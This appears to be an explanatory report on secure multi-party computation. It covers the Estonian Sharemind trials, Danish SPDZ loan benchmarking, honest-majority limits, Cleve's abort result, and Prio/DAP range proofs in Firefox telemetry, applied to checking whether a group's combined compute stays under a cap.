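| Place value | 512 | 256 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total (1,000) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Limit (900) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A person would read from the left and stop at 64, the first place where the digits differ. The total has a 1 there and the limit has a 0, so the total is larger. The servers cannot stop early, because where they stopped would reveal something about the total. They test every place for two conditions: the total has a 1 where the limit has a 0, and all the digits further left agree. For each test, they multiply hidden ones and zeros, and the product is 1 only if every factor is 1. In this example, the test succeeds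 at 64. It fails at 32 and 8, where the total also has a 1 and the limit a 0, because the digits at 64 differ. The servers then add the ten results and publish only the sum. Here it is 1, which means the total is over the limit. If the total were 900 or less, every result would be 0, and so would the sum.

The servers also have to obtain the total's binary digits, which can't be read from any one of the three random-looking shares that make up the total. In one method, each server splits each binary digit of its own share among all three servers. The servers then add the three hidden binary numbers column by column, using more multiplications to work out each carry.

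### Why rounds set the speed

The servers have to wait for each other's messages before they can finish a multiplication, and each such exchange is called a round. Bogdanov's slides from about 2012, *Easily programmable secure multi-party computation on integers, strings and floating point numbers*, list the rounds and times for 32-bit numbers on Sharemind servers in one laboratory.

| Operation | Rounds | Time for one | Time for each in a large batch |
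|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | not listed | 0.015 microseconds |
| Multiplication | 2 | 25.9 milliseconds | 1.8 microseconds |
| Greater-than | 8 | 113 milliseconds | 51 microseconds |
| Division by a secret number | 29 | 390 milliseconds | 534 microseconds |

In a large batch, a comparison takes about 3,400 times as long as an addition. Batching reduces the time per operation because the servers can pack thousands of values into one message. Rounds of communication are harder to reduce because each has to wait for the one before. Designers limit the number of rounds by combining binary digits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, so that 32 digits take five levels of multiplication instead of 31 successive multiplications.

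Faster processors do not reduce the delay caused by distance between servers. When Bogdanov put the servers on the west coast of the United States, in London and in Tokyo, the batch time for a comparison rose from 51 to 380 microseconds. Siim's 2016 slide presentation *Sharemind* gives a round-trip delay of 133 milliseconds between the western United States and western Europe. Eight rounds at that delay take about a second. A group of states could easily wait that long for one threshold check, but a tax office needs a very large number of comparisons.

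Matching invoices took most of the time in the Estonian trial. A program that must not reveal which record it is looking for often has to search all of them, while an ordinary database can go directly to the right one. The prototype's first version took nearly 13 hours to prepare the records of 1,000 companies and 51 hours for 2,000. The time roughly quadrupled when the data doubled, as one would expect if the program checked every record against every other. A second version split the work into parallel tasks and handled 2,000 companies in under two and a half hours. Applying the risk rules then took about nine minutes.

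The Board expected 80,000 companies to submit 50 million transactions a month. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues estimated that the prototype would need ten days to process them on hardware costing about €20,000.

Performance later improved greatly. In a rerun on rented Amazon servers, Siim reports, the system processed 80,000 companies and 100 million transactions in 2 hours 48 minutes, at a cost of $126. With the servers split between two European regions, it took 5 hours 5 minutes. A run across the Atlantic took almost nine hours for half as many companies, and technical problems stopped the full-sized test. One cloud company held all three servers in these tests, which removes the protection that using three servers is meant to provide. The software also saved time by revealing how many trading partners each company had, on the assumption that nobody could identify a company from that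 number.

### Why the Tax Board kept its own system

Cybernetica finished its technical report in June 2014. By then Parliament had passed a revised law that gave companies more time to prepare, and the President had signed it in May. This resolved the veto, which had been the strongest reason to try MPC. The Board continued with an unencrypted system, due to start late that year, and agreed to consider MPC for future projects.

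The Board's officials accepted that MPC would protect the data better than existing technology. They were not much concerned about the price of the hardware, although Cybernetica admits that buying and administering machines in the public sector can cost more than the benefit is worth. They were concerned about the ten-day processing time, because the Board processed VAT returns in three days.

The risk analysts had another objection that faster software would not have removed. The Board worked out its rules in private, but under MPC the other two operators, one of them representing the companies under investigation, would have had to see and approve the rules. The Director General liked the idea of more openness towards taxpayers but said it would require significant changes in how the Board analysed risk. Hiding the rules from the operators is possible in theory, but the operators could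 then no longer check whether the program was about to publish something it shouldn't.

A compute group would negotiate its rules openly, so this objection would matter less. But every contributor would then know exactly how far it could understate its figure without being flagged.

### Students' records and the law

Sharemind was tested on real government data in 2015. Estonian universities wanted to know why so many computing students failed to graduate, and suspected that they were taking jobs too early. The education ministry had records of who had graduated and the Tax Board had records of who had worked, but privacy and tax secrecy laws were an obstacle to combining them. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team linked 623,361 education records with 10,495,760 tax records. A state information authority, the finance ministry's computing centre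 and Cybernetica each ran a server.

To group records that belong to the same person, the servers first shuffle them so that nobody knows which row came from where. They then encrypt every personal identifier under a key that none of them holds in full, and publish the encrypted identifiers. Equal identifiers are still equal after encryption, so the servers can see which rows belong together and how many are in each group, but not whose they are. Each identifier needs only one encryption, so the servers don't have to compare every row with every other.

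The study found that computing students on bachelor's courses worked no more than other students. The Tax Board's usual safeguard, which leaves out anyone in a group of fewer than three similar people, would have removed 10 to 30 per cent of the sample and distorted the estimates.

Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate reviewed the plan and replied that the study needed no permission because it would not process personal data. Lawyers at the University of Göttingen later agreed about this study but declined to generalise, because a badly chosen query could still make the system publish facts about an identifiable person. Both opinions predate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. One step did involve ordinary personal data, because the ministry sent the Tax Board a plain list of students, and the two signed a separate contract to cover it.

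The server operators also signed a contract promising not to collude and to delete the data on a set date. The finance ministry's computing centre inspected the source code but lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography, so it relied on other researchers' reviews. A state would probably want its own cryptographers to review the cryptography before handing over shares of its compute figures.

Preparing the data took 385 hours (16 days) of computing, spread from March to June. A larger set of invented records had taken 60 hours in a laboratory. The operators had to restart the servers about 25 times, and each restart could take up to a working day because three organisations had to act. A mishandled blank field made most students appear to have no income, and correcting it took six days. The analyst then used the old script by mistake, which added eight more. Another error went unnoticed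 for a long time because the graphs looked plausible. Some graphs could not go into the final report because the operators had shut down the servers as agreed. Siim reports that a later redesign cut processing time in a test from 345 hours to 5, but it would not have caught any of these mistakes.

### Asking whether the total exceeds 900

The compute group's threshold check is far smaller. The servers add five numbers, compare the sum with 900 and publish one bit, where 1 means yes.

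Someone who could keep choosing new limits could find the exact total with the same halving search that works with false entries. If public sources put the total at no more than 1,412, the first yes leaves 512 possible values, and nine more questions identify the total as 1,000.

Sharemind guards against this because its servers run only programs that all the operators have installed. In the tax design, the other two operators could have refused if the Board had kept sending queries. For a compute group, the approved program would have to fix the limit, the dates and the list of contributors. Otherwise somebody could run the check on A's figure alone.

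Even with a fixed limit, a threshold check reveals more about the total when its answer changes. If the group was within its limit of 900 last quarter and is above it now, and everyone knows that compute grows by at most 5 per cent a quarter, the total must be between 900 and 945.

### Flagging D

To illustrate an anomaly flag, suppose a chip supplier joins the calculation and enters, as a secret input, the number of units it has delivered to each contributor. Its records imply 150 units for D, which has declared 70. The group has agreed to flag anyone who declares less than 60 per cent of recorded deliveries.

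As written, this rule requires a division, the slowest operation in Bogdanov's list. The servers can avoid it by multiplying D's figure by 10 and the supplier's by 6. Each server multiplies its own shares without sending any messages, because 10 and 6 are public. The servers then compare 700 with 900, and the calculation returns "D" because 700 is smaller.

Matching the two records is easy with five named contributors, but it would be harder if the supplier's customers were subsidiaries, resellers and cloud companies. Estonian invoices include the registration numbers of both companies, and a compute group would need an equivalent identifier, such as a serial number for every chip.

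D may be innocent. It may have resold some chips or still have them in a warehouse, or the supplier may have counted an order it later cancelled. A mismatch shows that two records disagree, but not which is wrong. Verifying the supplier's records is a separate problem. The 60 per cent rule allows for ordinary discrepancies, whereas the Estonian prototype flagged a difference of even one cent.

The Estonian rule about trading partners would have spread false alarms widely. The test data had about ten partners per company, and the Board suspected some 13 per cent of taxpayers. If the suspects were scattered at random, about three-quarters of companies would have had at least one among their partners. Fraudsters probably trade with each other more often than chance would predict, which would lower the figure. In a compute group whose members all buy from one supplier, though, a single flag could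 spread through the supplier to every member.

Tolerance also lets contributors under-report. D could declare 90 of its 150 units and hide the other 60 without being flagged. A percentage rule lets the largest contributor hide the most. A's declared 620 units would pass even if the supplier had delivered 1,033, and the missing 413 would be more than B, C, D and E have together. The group could also flag any gap above a fixed number of units, which would take one more comparison.

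The group must also decide who sees a flag. In Estonia, only the Tax Board would have received the names of flagged companies. But the prototype showed all three operators how many trading partners each flagged company had, and a company with an unusual number would have been easy to recognise. Bogdanov and colleagues warn in their technical report that this could damage a company's reputation without cause and that a real system must not reveal these numbers. With five contributors, almost any detail of this kind would point to one of them.

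Telling D first, in private, would be fairer because D could explain, but the flag would reveal that the supplier had recorded at least 117 units, which would help D choose a safer figure next time. A supplier that could see whether a flag appeared would learn whether D had declared fewer than 90 units. An inspector who knows neither figure would learn the least. The percentage must also stay fixed, for the same reason as the limit of 900. If somebody reran the rule at 50 per cent and then at 45, D would fail the first test and pass the second, and the supplier could place D's declared figure between 68 and 74.

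## Loan benchmarking in Denmark: computing when a server may cheat

The systems in Boston and Estonia relied on server operators to follow the protocol. A Danish prototype from 2015 let banks compare their customers with confidential accounts that belonged to a consultancy, and a bank could rely on the answer even if one of the two servers cheated. Damgård, Damgård and colleagues (2015) describe the system and how they adapted an existing protocol, SPDZ, to build it in *Confidential Benchmarking based on Multiparty Computation*.

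### Scoring farms against hidden accounts

Many Danish farmers had too much debt and too little income, and some small and medium-sized banks had up to 35 per cent of their loans and guarantees in farming and fishing. The banks wanted to know which of their farming customers ran efficient farms and so were more likely to repay. To judge that, they needed accounts from many comparable farms, but farmers do not have to publish their accounts. A consultancy had about 7,500 sets of accounts but had to keep them confidential. A bank could not send the consultancy a customer's figures either, because the consultancy would probably recognise the farm and learn whom the bank was assessing.

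The system gave each farm a score by comparing it with the best mix of other farms. Suppose a farm spends 100 and produces 80. One of its peers spends 80 and produces 90, and another spends 120 and produces 110. An equal mix of the two peers spends 100 and produces 100, so the farm scores 80 per cent. The real model had five inputs (labour, land, liquid capital, other capital and variable costs) and one output. For a farm with inputs xₖ and output y, it looked for weights λⱼ on the other farms that made θ as large as possible, subject to

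Σ λⱼxⱼₖ ≤ xₖ for every input k, Σ λⱼyⱼ ≥ θy, Σ λⱼ = 1, and no negative weights.

The score is 1/θ, and in the example θ is 1.25. This kind of problem is called a linear program. The usual way to solve one, the simplex algorithm, improves a trial answer step by step. Each step needs thousands of multiplications, as well as comparisons, and the servers had to do them all on hidden numbers.

The banks learned something new from the scores, since farms with similar debt ratios had very different scores. A bank could also upload a hidden list of its customers and get back a summary for all of them. The servers went through every entry in the database to produce the summary, so the entries they read did not reveal which farms were on the list.

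The prototype's two developers, the Alexandra Institute and a company called Partisia, each controlled one server. For commercial use, the team expected the consultancy to run one and the Danish Bankers Association the other. Each side of the market would then have controlled a server, and the two sides would have had a reason not to collude.

The published account ends with testing. Selected banks tried a demonstration version and responded well, and the team scheduled a second round of tests for the end of October 2015. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes an earlier Danish use of MPC in January 2008, which they call the first large-scale practical application of MPC.

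A score took about 25 seconds, partly because the consultancy could first search its own accounts, without cryptography, for the farms that could affect the answer. This reduced 2,645 crop farms to 63 and 1,786 pig farms to 70. A compute group could not take this shortcut, because no member would have everyone's figures. Both servers also ran in the same Amazon data centre. When the team increased the delay between them tenfold, the calculation took about three times as long. Because Amazon hosted both servers, it could in principle have combined their shares.

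### A check value on every number

SPDZ, which Damgård, Pastro, Smart and Zakarias published in 2012, protects the calculation even if all but one of the servers are malicious. Like the Boston method, it splits each number into shares that add up to it. But with sharing alone, a server could add 5 to its share of D's figure, changing the figure from 70 to 75, without being detected.

SPDZ therefore attaches to every number a check value equal to the number multiplied by a secret key. The servers hold the key in shares, so none of them knows it. With a key of 4,321, the check value of 70 is 2,260, the remainder when 70 × 4,321 = 302,470 is divided by 10,007. The check value of 75 is 3,851. To hide the change, the server would have to add the difference, 1,591, to its share of the check value. This difference is five times the key modulo 10,007, so the server cannot work it out without knowing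 the key.

The servers can test a number without revealing the key. Once they have announced the number, each server multiplies it by its own share of the key and subtracts the result from its share of the check value. These differences add up to zero if the number is right.

| | Combined | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D's figure | 70 | 5,821 | 977 | 3,279 |
| Key | 4,321 | 6,650 | 3,905 | 3,773 |
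| Check value | 2,260 | 1,204 | 8,830 | 2,233 |
| Test if the servers announce 70 | 0 | 6,033 | 5,669 | 8,312 |
| Test if server 3 turns it into 75 | 8,416 | 2,804 | 6,158 | 9,461 |

Each server must commit to its answer, as if in a sealed envelope, before it sees the others. Otherwise the last server could choose whatever number made the sum zero. In practice the servers would run the same test on the final total and on the masked numbers they exchange during multiplication, and would never announce D's figure.

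Server 3 could still guess the correction, but each of the 10,007 possible keys requires a different one, so it has one chance in 10,007 of escaping detection. It gets only one try, because the servers stop when a test fails. The Danish system used a 512-bit modulus, which makes the chance smaller than one in 10^150.

The results of addition and multiplication also have check values. The five contributors' check values add up to 7,983, the correct check value for their total of 1,000. Multiplication uses the same kind of triples as in Estonia, but with check values added.

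The test has two limits that matter for a compute group. A result of 8,416 shows that something is wrong but not which server caused it, so an honest operator could be accused. And if D itself enters a false figure, that figure gets a valid check value, so the test does not catch it.

### Contributors that run no server

SPDZ originally required everyone who supplied a figure to run a server and take part in the preparations. A bank that wants one score will not do that. The main novelty of the Danish work was a way to avoid this requirement.

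Suppose D wants to enter 70. The servers have already prepared a random number, say 4,000, which none of them knows. Each server sends D its share of that number. D subtracts 4,000 from 70 and sends the result, 6,077 modulo 10,007, to all the servers. They add this to the hidden 4,000 and obtain a hidden 70 with a valid check value. The random number hides D's figure from the servers, as the masks did in Boston.

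Returning a result is harder, because D has no share of the key and cannot join in the test. The servers therefore multiply the result, y, by a fresh random number, r, and send D their shares of y, r and the product. D checks that the product equals y times r. A server that tampered with y would have to guess r to pass this check.

Damgård and colleagues noticed that this still leaked information. A malicious server could alter r and leave the other numbers alone. If y is not zero, the product no longer matches and D rejects the result. But if y is zero, the product is zero whatever r is, and D accepts. The server can therefore learn whether the result was zero by watching whether D rejects it. In a threshold check where 0 means "within the limit", this reveals the outcome of the check. They fixed the leak by protecting r with its own check.

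Contributors can go offline once they have sent their figures. Romanini (2025), in *Unlocking Cross-Organizational Insights*, credits the Danish paper for the same client-and-server design in Carbyne Stack, a later open-source system for running MPC in the cloud.

### Preparing the random numbers

The servers have to produce all the triples and random numbers, with their check values, without any server learning what the numbers are. This takes slow public-key cryptography, which SPDZ does in advance so that the calculation itself can be fast.

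The 25 seconds in Denmark did not include this preparation. The team reused one fixed set of prepared numbers, which is insecure but gives realistic times for the rest of the work. Each step of the simplex algorithm used about 4,000 multiplications, and the team estimated from published speeds that preparing them would take about two minutes per step. A score that needed ten steps would take about 20 minutes to prepare. A weaker version, which gives a cheating server a one-in-five chance of success, would cut preparation to about 20 seconds per step.

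Twenty minutes is a serious delay for a bank with a customer waiting. But a compute group that publishes one total a year would know the date in advance, so its servers could prepare over a weekend.

### What an honest majority can guarantee

SPDZ keeps the figures secret and detects a false result, but it cannot guarantee a result. Other protocols can, if enough servers are honest. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) proved how many servers must be honest when the attackers have unlimited computing power and each pair of servers has a private channel.

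Their method uses a form of secret sharing that Adi Shamir invented in 1979. To share 70, D picks a random slope, say 1,000, and draws a straight line that starts at a height of 70 at point 0. It gives servers 1 to 4 the line's heights at points 1 to 4, which are 1,070, 2,070, 3,070 and 4,070. A server can't work out the 70 from its own share, because a line through a single point can start at any height, but any two servers can find the line and the 70 by combining their shares.

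Suppose server 4 falsely reports 5,000. The other three points still lie on one line, so everyone can see which point is wrong and recover the 70 without it. This fails with only three servers. If server 3 falsely reports 3,500, each pair of points fits a different line, and nobody can tell which of the three lines is D's.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups, with curves in place of lines. Ben-Or and colleagues showed that the servers can finish any calculation correctly if fewer than a third of them are malicious. If all the servers are at least semi-honest, the figures stay secret as long as fewer than half collude. The limit of one half comes from multiplication. Multiplying two lines gives a curve that takes three points to fix instead of two, so there must be at least three servers. Some calculations are impossible beyond either limit.

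The following year, Rabin and Ben-Or's *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* raised the limit for malicious servers to just under half. Their protocols also need a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message, and have a tiny chance of error.

| Servers | Semi-honest servers that may collude | Malicious servers, no error | Malicious servers, with broadcast and a tiny chance of error |
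|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Proofs of this kind can contain mistakes. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (Cramer, 1998) pointed out that one component of Rabin and Ben-Or's protocol was not secure against an adaptive attacker, which can choose its victims while the protocol is running, and supplied a faster replacement. The theorem still held, but a group that had built the original version would have had a security flaw in its system for nine years.

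Guaranteeing a result weakens secrecy. If any three of five servers can finish the calculation without the other two, then any three can also pool their shares and read every contributor's figure. SPDZ keeps the figures secret as long as one server is honest, but the calculation stops if any server is missing. If each of the five contributors ran a server and B, C and D were close allies, A could not safely accept a system in which any three servers could read its figure. A would probably prefer SPDZ, and the other members would then have to accept that A could halt the calculation at any time.

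### Leaving after seeing the answer

The worst time for a server to drop out is just after it has learned the answer. In the earlier additive sharing example, the three servers publish column sums of 3,613, 6,692 and 702. Suppose server 3 waits for the other two to publish, adds its own 702, learns that the total is 1,000, and then publishes nothing. The others are left with two random-looking numbers. Making every server commit to its sum beforehand would not help, since server 3 could refuse to reveal the sum it committed to.

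Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that no exchange of messages can solve this if half or more of the participants may cheat. The proof concerns two computers that must agree on a random bit, the equivalent of tossing a coin over the telephone. At every point in the exchange, each computer has a default answer, which it will give if the other stops responding. Before they exchange any messages, the two defaults are independent and match only by chance. By the end they should match. Somewhere in between, one computer must gain information about the outcome before the other does, and it can quit then if the likely outcome is unfavorable to it.

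The cheat does not need to forge anything. It runs the protocol honestly and only decides when to stop. If two honest computers would always agree, then in a protocol of r rounds one of them can shift the odds of the other's bit by at least

1 / (8r + 2).

With ten rounds, that is 1 in 82, enough to make a fair coin land on the preferred side at least 51.2 per cent of the time. More rounds reduce the advantage but never remove it. The result extends to any number of servers, because one can treat them as two blocs of roughly equal size. It also rules out a general method for ensuring that either everyone gets the answer or nobody does, since any such method could be used to toss a fair coin.

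A bank that walked out of the computation would breach its contract and might be sued, but a state could benefit from walking out. If A runs one of the servers and sees that the group has exceeded its limit of 900, it could disconnect and blame a power failure. A would then know the answer and the others would not. They might guess it, because a server that fails just before an unwelcome result looks suspicious. But the Estonian operators had to restart their servers about 25 times in a single study, so A's excuse would be plausible.

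Running the calculation again could make matters worse, because A has learned that the total is too high and could now enter a lower figure. To prevent this, the group could require every contributor to publish a cryptographic commitment to its figure before the first attempt. A commitment hides the figure but stops its owner from changing it later, so the servers could check that the second run used the same numbers.

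The agreement could also remove the benefit of walking out, for example by treating a missing answer as a "yes" and triggering the same inspection or consultation as a breach. An operator that wanted to cause trouble could then set off an inspection by unplugging its machine, so the group would need a way to replace a failed server quickly. Operators with no stake in the answer would have less reason to leave, but the contributors would have to agree on who is neutral.

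### What the protection costs

*MP-SPDZ* (Keller, 2020) presents software that can run the same program under 30 variants of MPC, which allows a fair comparison of their speeds. One test multiplies two lists of 100,000 hidden numbers pair by pair and adds up the products. Keller ran it on one computer and then over a simulated long-distance connection of 100 megabits per second with a round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds.

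| Type of protection | One computer | Long-distance connection | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest, honest majority (three servers) | 0.03 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 1.6 MB |
| Malicious, honest majority | 0.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 83 MB |
| Semi-honest, no honest majority (two servers) | 0.9 seconds | 29 seconds | 312 MB |
| Malicious, no honest majority (SPDZ) | 67 seconds | 170 seconds | 592 MB |

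The SPDZ times include preparing the triples but not creating the initial encryption keys. Over the long-distance connection, SPDZ took almost 190 times as long as the fastest option. Most of that difference comes from no longer assuming that a majority of the servers are honest. A protocol that kept this assumption and protected against malicious servers took 14 seconds.

Keller's tests of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, show the same pattern. All of them allowed for two dishonest servers. With five servers, and therefore an honest majority, the regression took 17 seconds under semi-honest security and 44 seconds under malicious security. With three servers, the fastest semi-honest protocol took 63 seconds, and the fastest malicious one took almost 18 minutes and sent 218 gigabytes of data. Adding two servers therefore made the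 regression about 24 times faster under malicious security. But using five servers requires three honest operators instead of one.

Comparisons work on binary digits, so a version of the multiplication test that handles every number digit by digit is a better guide to their speed. For two dishonest servers, this test took 107 seconds with five semi-honest servers and 232 seconds with malicious security. With three servers, the times were 65 and 1,029 seconds. The slowest run averaged about 10 milliseconds per product, and comparing two numbers takes fewer steps than multiplying them. As in Estonia, these are averages over a large batch and do not apply to a single comparison.

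All the protocols in Keller's software that protect against malicious servers stop when they detect cheating, even where an honest majority would in theory allow the servers to finish. Keller says this is because ensuring that the honest parties also get the result adds relatively high overhead. A compute group that wanted the full guarantees of Rabin and Ben-Or would need different software.

Companies often decide that they don't need protection against malicious servers. Romanini's team uses Carbyne Stack and MP-SPDZ to combine data, such as advertising views, from several firms. The team added a semi-honest option without check values because it was more efficient. Legal contracts bind the participants, and the team placed the servers close together with one cloud provider to reduce delays and costs.

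A compute group has less reason to save computing time. Its threshold check needs a few hundred multiplications, whereas SPDZ completed 100,000 in 170 seconds over a slow connection. The comparison with the threshold would add perhaps a few dozen rounds of messages, which would take several seconds at 100 milliseconds per round.

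## Firefox usage statistics: rejecting malformed reports at large scale

The check values in the Danish system expose a server that alters a number, but they do not catch an absurd number entered by a contributor. Divvi Up, a service that collects statistics from the Firefox browser, solves part of that problem. Its servers reject any figure outside a permitted range without seeing the figure. Divvi Up belongs to the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the American nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. By July 2026 it had processed over 4.5 billion reports in more than three years of operation, with peaks above 450 million a week, according to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026). These figures come from the operators themselves and count reports, of which one browser may send many.

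Divvi Up grew out of a service that ISRG built during the COVID-19 pandemic to collect statistics from exposure notification apps, according to the Internet Society Foundation, which has funded Divvi Up. Firefox became a notable user because its maker, Mozilla, has strict rules against collecting anything that could reveal which websites a person visits. Smaller users include Horizontal, which Divvi Up's *Bringing Privacy-respecting Telemetry to Human Rights Defenders* names among the first.

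### From browser to total

Divvi Up follows the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), which Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) specify in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*. DAP uses exactly two servers: a leader, which coordinates the work, and a helper. For Firefox, Mozilla runs one and Divvi Up runs the other.

The browser splits each measurement into two additive shares, encrypts one for each server and sends both to the leader. The leader passes on the helper's share but cannot read or change it. The two servers then check together that the hidden measurement has the permitted form. If it does, each adds its share to a running sum. At the end, Mozilla receives one partial sum from each server and adds the two, as Divvi Up explains.

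Further rules limit what the totals reveal. Every report carries a random identifier so the servers can refuse to count it twice. The servers release a total only when it covers an agreed minimum number of reports. After releasing it, they reject late reports for the same batch, because the difference between the old total and a new one would reveal the data in the late reports.

### What had held earlier systems back

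Jones and Geoghegan name speed as one of three obstacles that kept MPC out of everyday use. General-purpose MPC can calculate anything, but it needs too much computation for the volume of data that a popular program produces. DAP handles only a few kinds of statistic, such as sums, counts and histograms, and a browser needs less than a millisecond to prepare a report. In *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, their slides for a privacy engineering conference, Geoghegan and Jones (2026) estimate that a helper processing 100 million reports a week on Amazon's cloud would cost about $2,000 a month, or roughly half a cent per thousand reports. The leader would presumably cost more because it does most of the work.

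The need for expertise was another obstacle. Earlier projects, including those in Boston and Estonia, typically needed a cryptographer to design and check each new calculation. DAP offers ready-made configurations that specialists have reviewed, although its users still need people who understand statistics and privacy.

In the operators' view, the hardest obstacle was finding an independent organisation willing to run the other server. A company that runs both servers can read everything, so it has to persuade another organisation to maintain a server around the clock for a calculation in which that organisation has no stake. Divvi Up markets itself as that independent operator.

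### Proving that a figure is in range

The validity check comes from *Prio* (2017), a system that builds on plain additive sharing and protects it against malicious contributors. The plain scheme needs that protection because a share of a nonsensical figure looks just like a share of a sensible one. If A claims 6,200 instead of 620, the total comes out at 6,580, and neither server can detect the error.

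Negative numbers are worse for a group with a limit. Modulo 10,007, the number 9,907 acts as −100. If E entered 9,907 instead of its true 40, it would lower the total by 140, which is more compute than it owns. The total would fall from 1,000 to 860, and the group would appear to be under its limit of 900.

To rule this out, the contributor submits its figure as ten binary digits and shares each digit separately. Ten digits can express every whole number from 0 to 1,023. A's 620 is 512 + 64 + 32 + 8 + 4, so it has a 1 in those five places and a 0 in the others. But the servers see only shares, so a dishonest contributor could submit a number other than 0 or 1 as a digit. With a 12 in the 512 place and a 1 in the places for 32, 16 and 8, A's "digits" would add up to 6,200.

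The servers therefore have to confirm that each hidden digit x is 0 or 1, which is the case exactly when

x(x − 1) = 0.

For a 12, the product is 132. The servers could multiply the hidden numbers with Beaver triples, as in Estonia, but with ten digits per report and millions of reports, they would need an enormous number of triples. Prio shifts the work to the contributor. A knows its own digits and can multiply them without cryptography. It sends the servers a validity proof, which lets them check the multiplication without learning the digits.

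In simplified form, the proof for the 512 place works like this. A picks a random number, say 7, and draws a straight line that has a height of 7 at point 0 and the height of the digit at point 1. If the digit is 1, the height at point x is 7 − 6x. A then multiplies the line by itself minus 1, which gives the curve

(7 − 6x)(6 − 6x) = 36x² − 78x + 42.

At point 1, the curve's height equals the product for the digit, so it has to be 0. A splits the 7, the digit and the curve's three coefficients into shares and sends the shares to the servers.

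The servers now choose a point that A could not have predicted, say 5. Each can calculate its shares of the line's and the curve's heights there on its own, because this takes only additions and multiplications by public numbers. They swap these shares and find that the line is at −23 and the curve at 552. Since −23 × −24 = 552, the curve passes the test. The servers learn nothing about the digit from the −23, because any other digit could also have produced it with a different random number in place of the 7.

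The table compares this with two attempts to pass off a 12 as a digit. In one, A sends the curve that belongs to the 12, and in the other, A sends the honest curve from above.

| | Digit 1 | Digit 12, true curve | Digit 12, false curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at point 5 | −23 | 32 | 32 |
| That height times itself minus 1 | 552 | 992 | 992 |
| Curve at point 5 | 552 | 992 | 552 |
| Curve at point 1 | 0 | 132 | 0 |
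| Result | accepted | rejected | rejected |

Two different curves of this type meet at no more than two points, so the chance that the servers pick a point where a forgery fits is about one in 5,000. To check all ten digits at once, A replaces the line with a curve through eleven points, and the servers still test only one random point. The forger's chance would then be about one in 500 with a modulus of 10,007. Real systems use a far larger modulus, which makes the chance negligible.

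Firefox uses Prio3, a successor to Prio. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) specify it in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* and write that it keeps Prio's framework but is much faster because of later techniques. Since a January 2026 draft, Prio3 can also enforce any maximum with fewer binary digits. Limiting a value to 700 instead of 1,023, for example, takes ten digits where it previously took twenty.

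### What the proof lets through

If A enters 310 instead of its true 620, the proof succeeds. The number 310 has valid binary digits, and the servers add it to the others' 380 to get 690, which is below the limit. Geoghegan and colleagues make the same distinction between validity and correctness. In their example, a user spends 30 seconds on a task and reports 60. DAP can stop that user from reporting a million seconds or −20, but it isn't designed to detect the false 60.

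Mozilla can tolerate this because one false 60 barely changes an average over a million browsers, whereas A's false 310 removes almost a third of the group's total. The upper limit also guards only against overstatement. A prankster with a browser may want to inflate a statistic, but a state under a joint cap wants to understate its figure. The range check does rule out negative entries, so no contributor can hide more than it has. It would also catch some honest mistakes. If E entered 40,000 chips in a field meant for 40 units, the servers would reject the entry even if E's own software had missed the error.

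The group could use public information to narrow the range of totals it accepts. Suppose A's published accounts and satellite images of its data centres show that it has at least 500 units. The group could then require A to submit its total minus 500. A claim of 310 would become −190, which has no valid encoding. But A could still claim exactly 500 even if it had more, and preventing this would require figures that A cannot alter before they enter the calculation.

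### Secrecy needs one honest server, a correct total needs both

The specification provides two guarantees, which rest on different assumptions. One is secrecy, which holds as long as at least one server is honest. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, an attacker who controls the other server, some of the contributors and whoever receives the total learns nothing about the honest contributors' figures beyond what the total reveals.

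The total is correct only if both servers are honest. A dishonest server can announce a false partial sum and so change the total by any amount. It can also leave out reports or interfere with the validity check. DAP has no equivalent of the secret check values that exposed a cheating server in the Danish design.

The validity proof fails if a server helps a contributor cheat. The servers derive their test points from a secret verification key, and Geoghegan and colleagues warn that a contributor who knows the key can forge a proof for an invalid figure. In the example above, if the helper tells A in advance that the test point will be 5, A can keep its 12 and send the "curve" 248(x − 1). This is 0 at point 1 and 992 at point 5, so it passes the servers' checks. A contributor that ran one of the servers would always know the key, so it could enter −500 at any time.

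Adding servers would better protect secrecy but make the total easier to falsify, because secrecy fails only if every operator is dishonest, while a single dishonest operator can falsify the total. If each operator independently has a 10 per cent chance of being dishonest, two servers give a 1 per cent risk to secrecy and a 19 per cent risk to the total. With five servers, the risks are 0.001 per cent and 41 per cent. DAP permits only two servers, though Prio3 can work with more.

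Jones and Geoghegan promise Firefox users "publicly verifiable guarantees" that nobody outside their device can learn what they do online. This overstates what the public can verify, because outsiders can read the source code but can't see whether two operators are secretly exchanging shares.

### Drafts on the way to a standard

Engineers from Divvi Up, Cloudflare and Mozilla began work on DAP in February 2021, according to Divvi Up's *The Distributed Aggregation Protocol*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, adopted it as a working-group draft in March 2022. It is still a draft, although Geoghegan and Jones call it an "IETF standard" in their slides. The twentieth revision is dated 21 October 2026. The working group has reached consensus on the draft but still has to deal with an issue from its final review. It has not yet sent the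 draft to the IETF's steering group for approval, which it had scheduled for December 2023.

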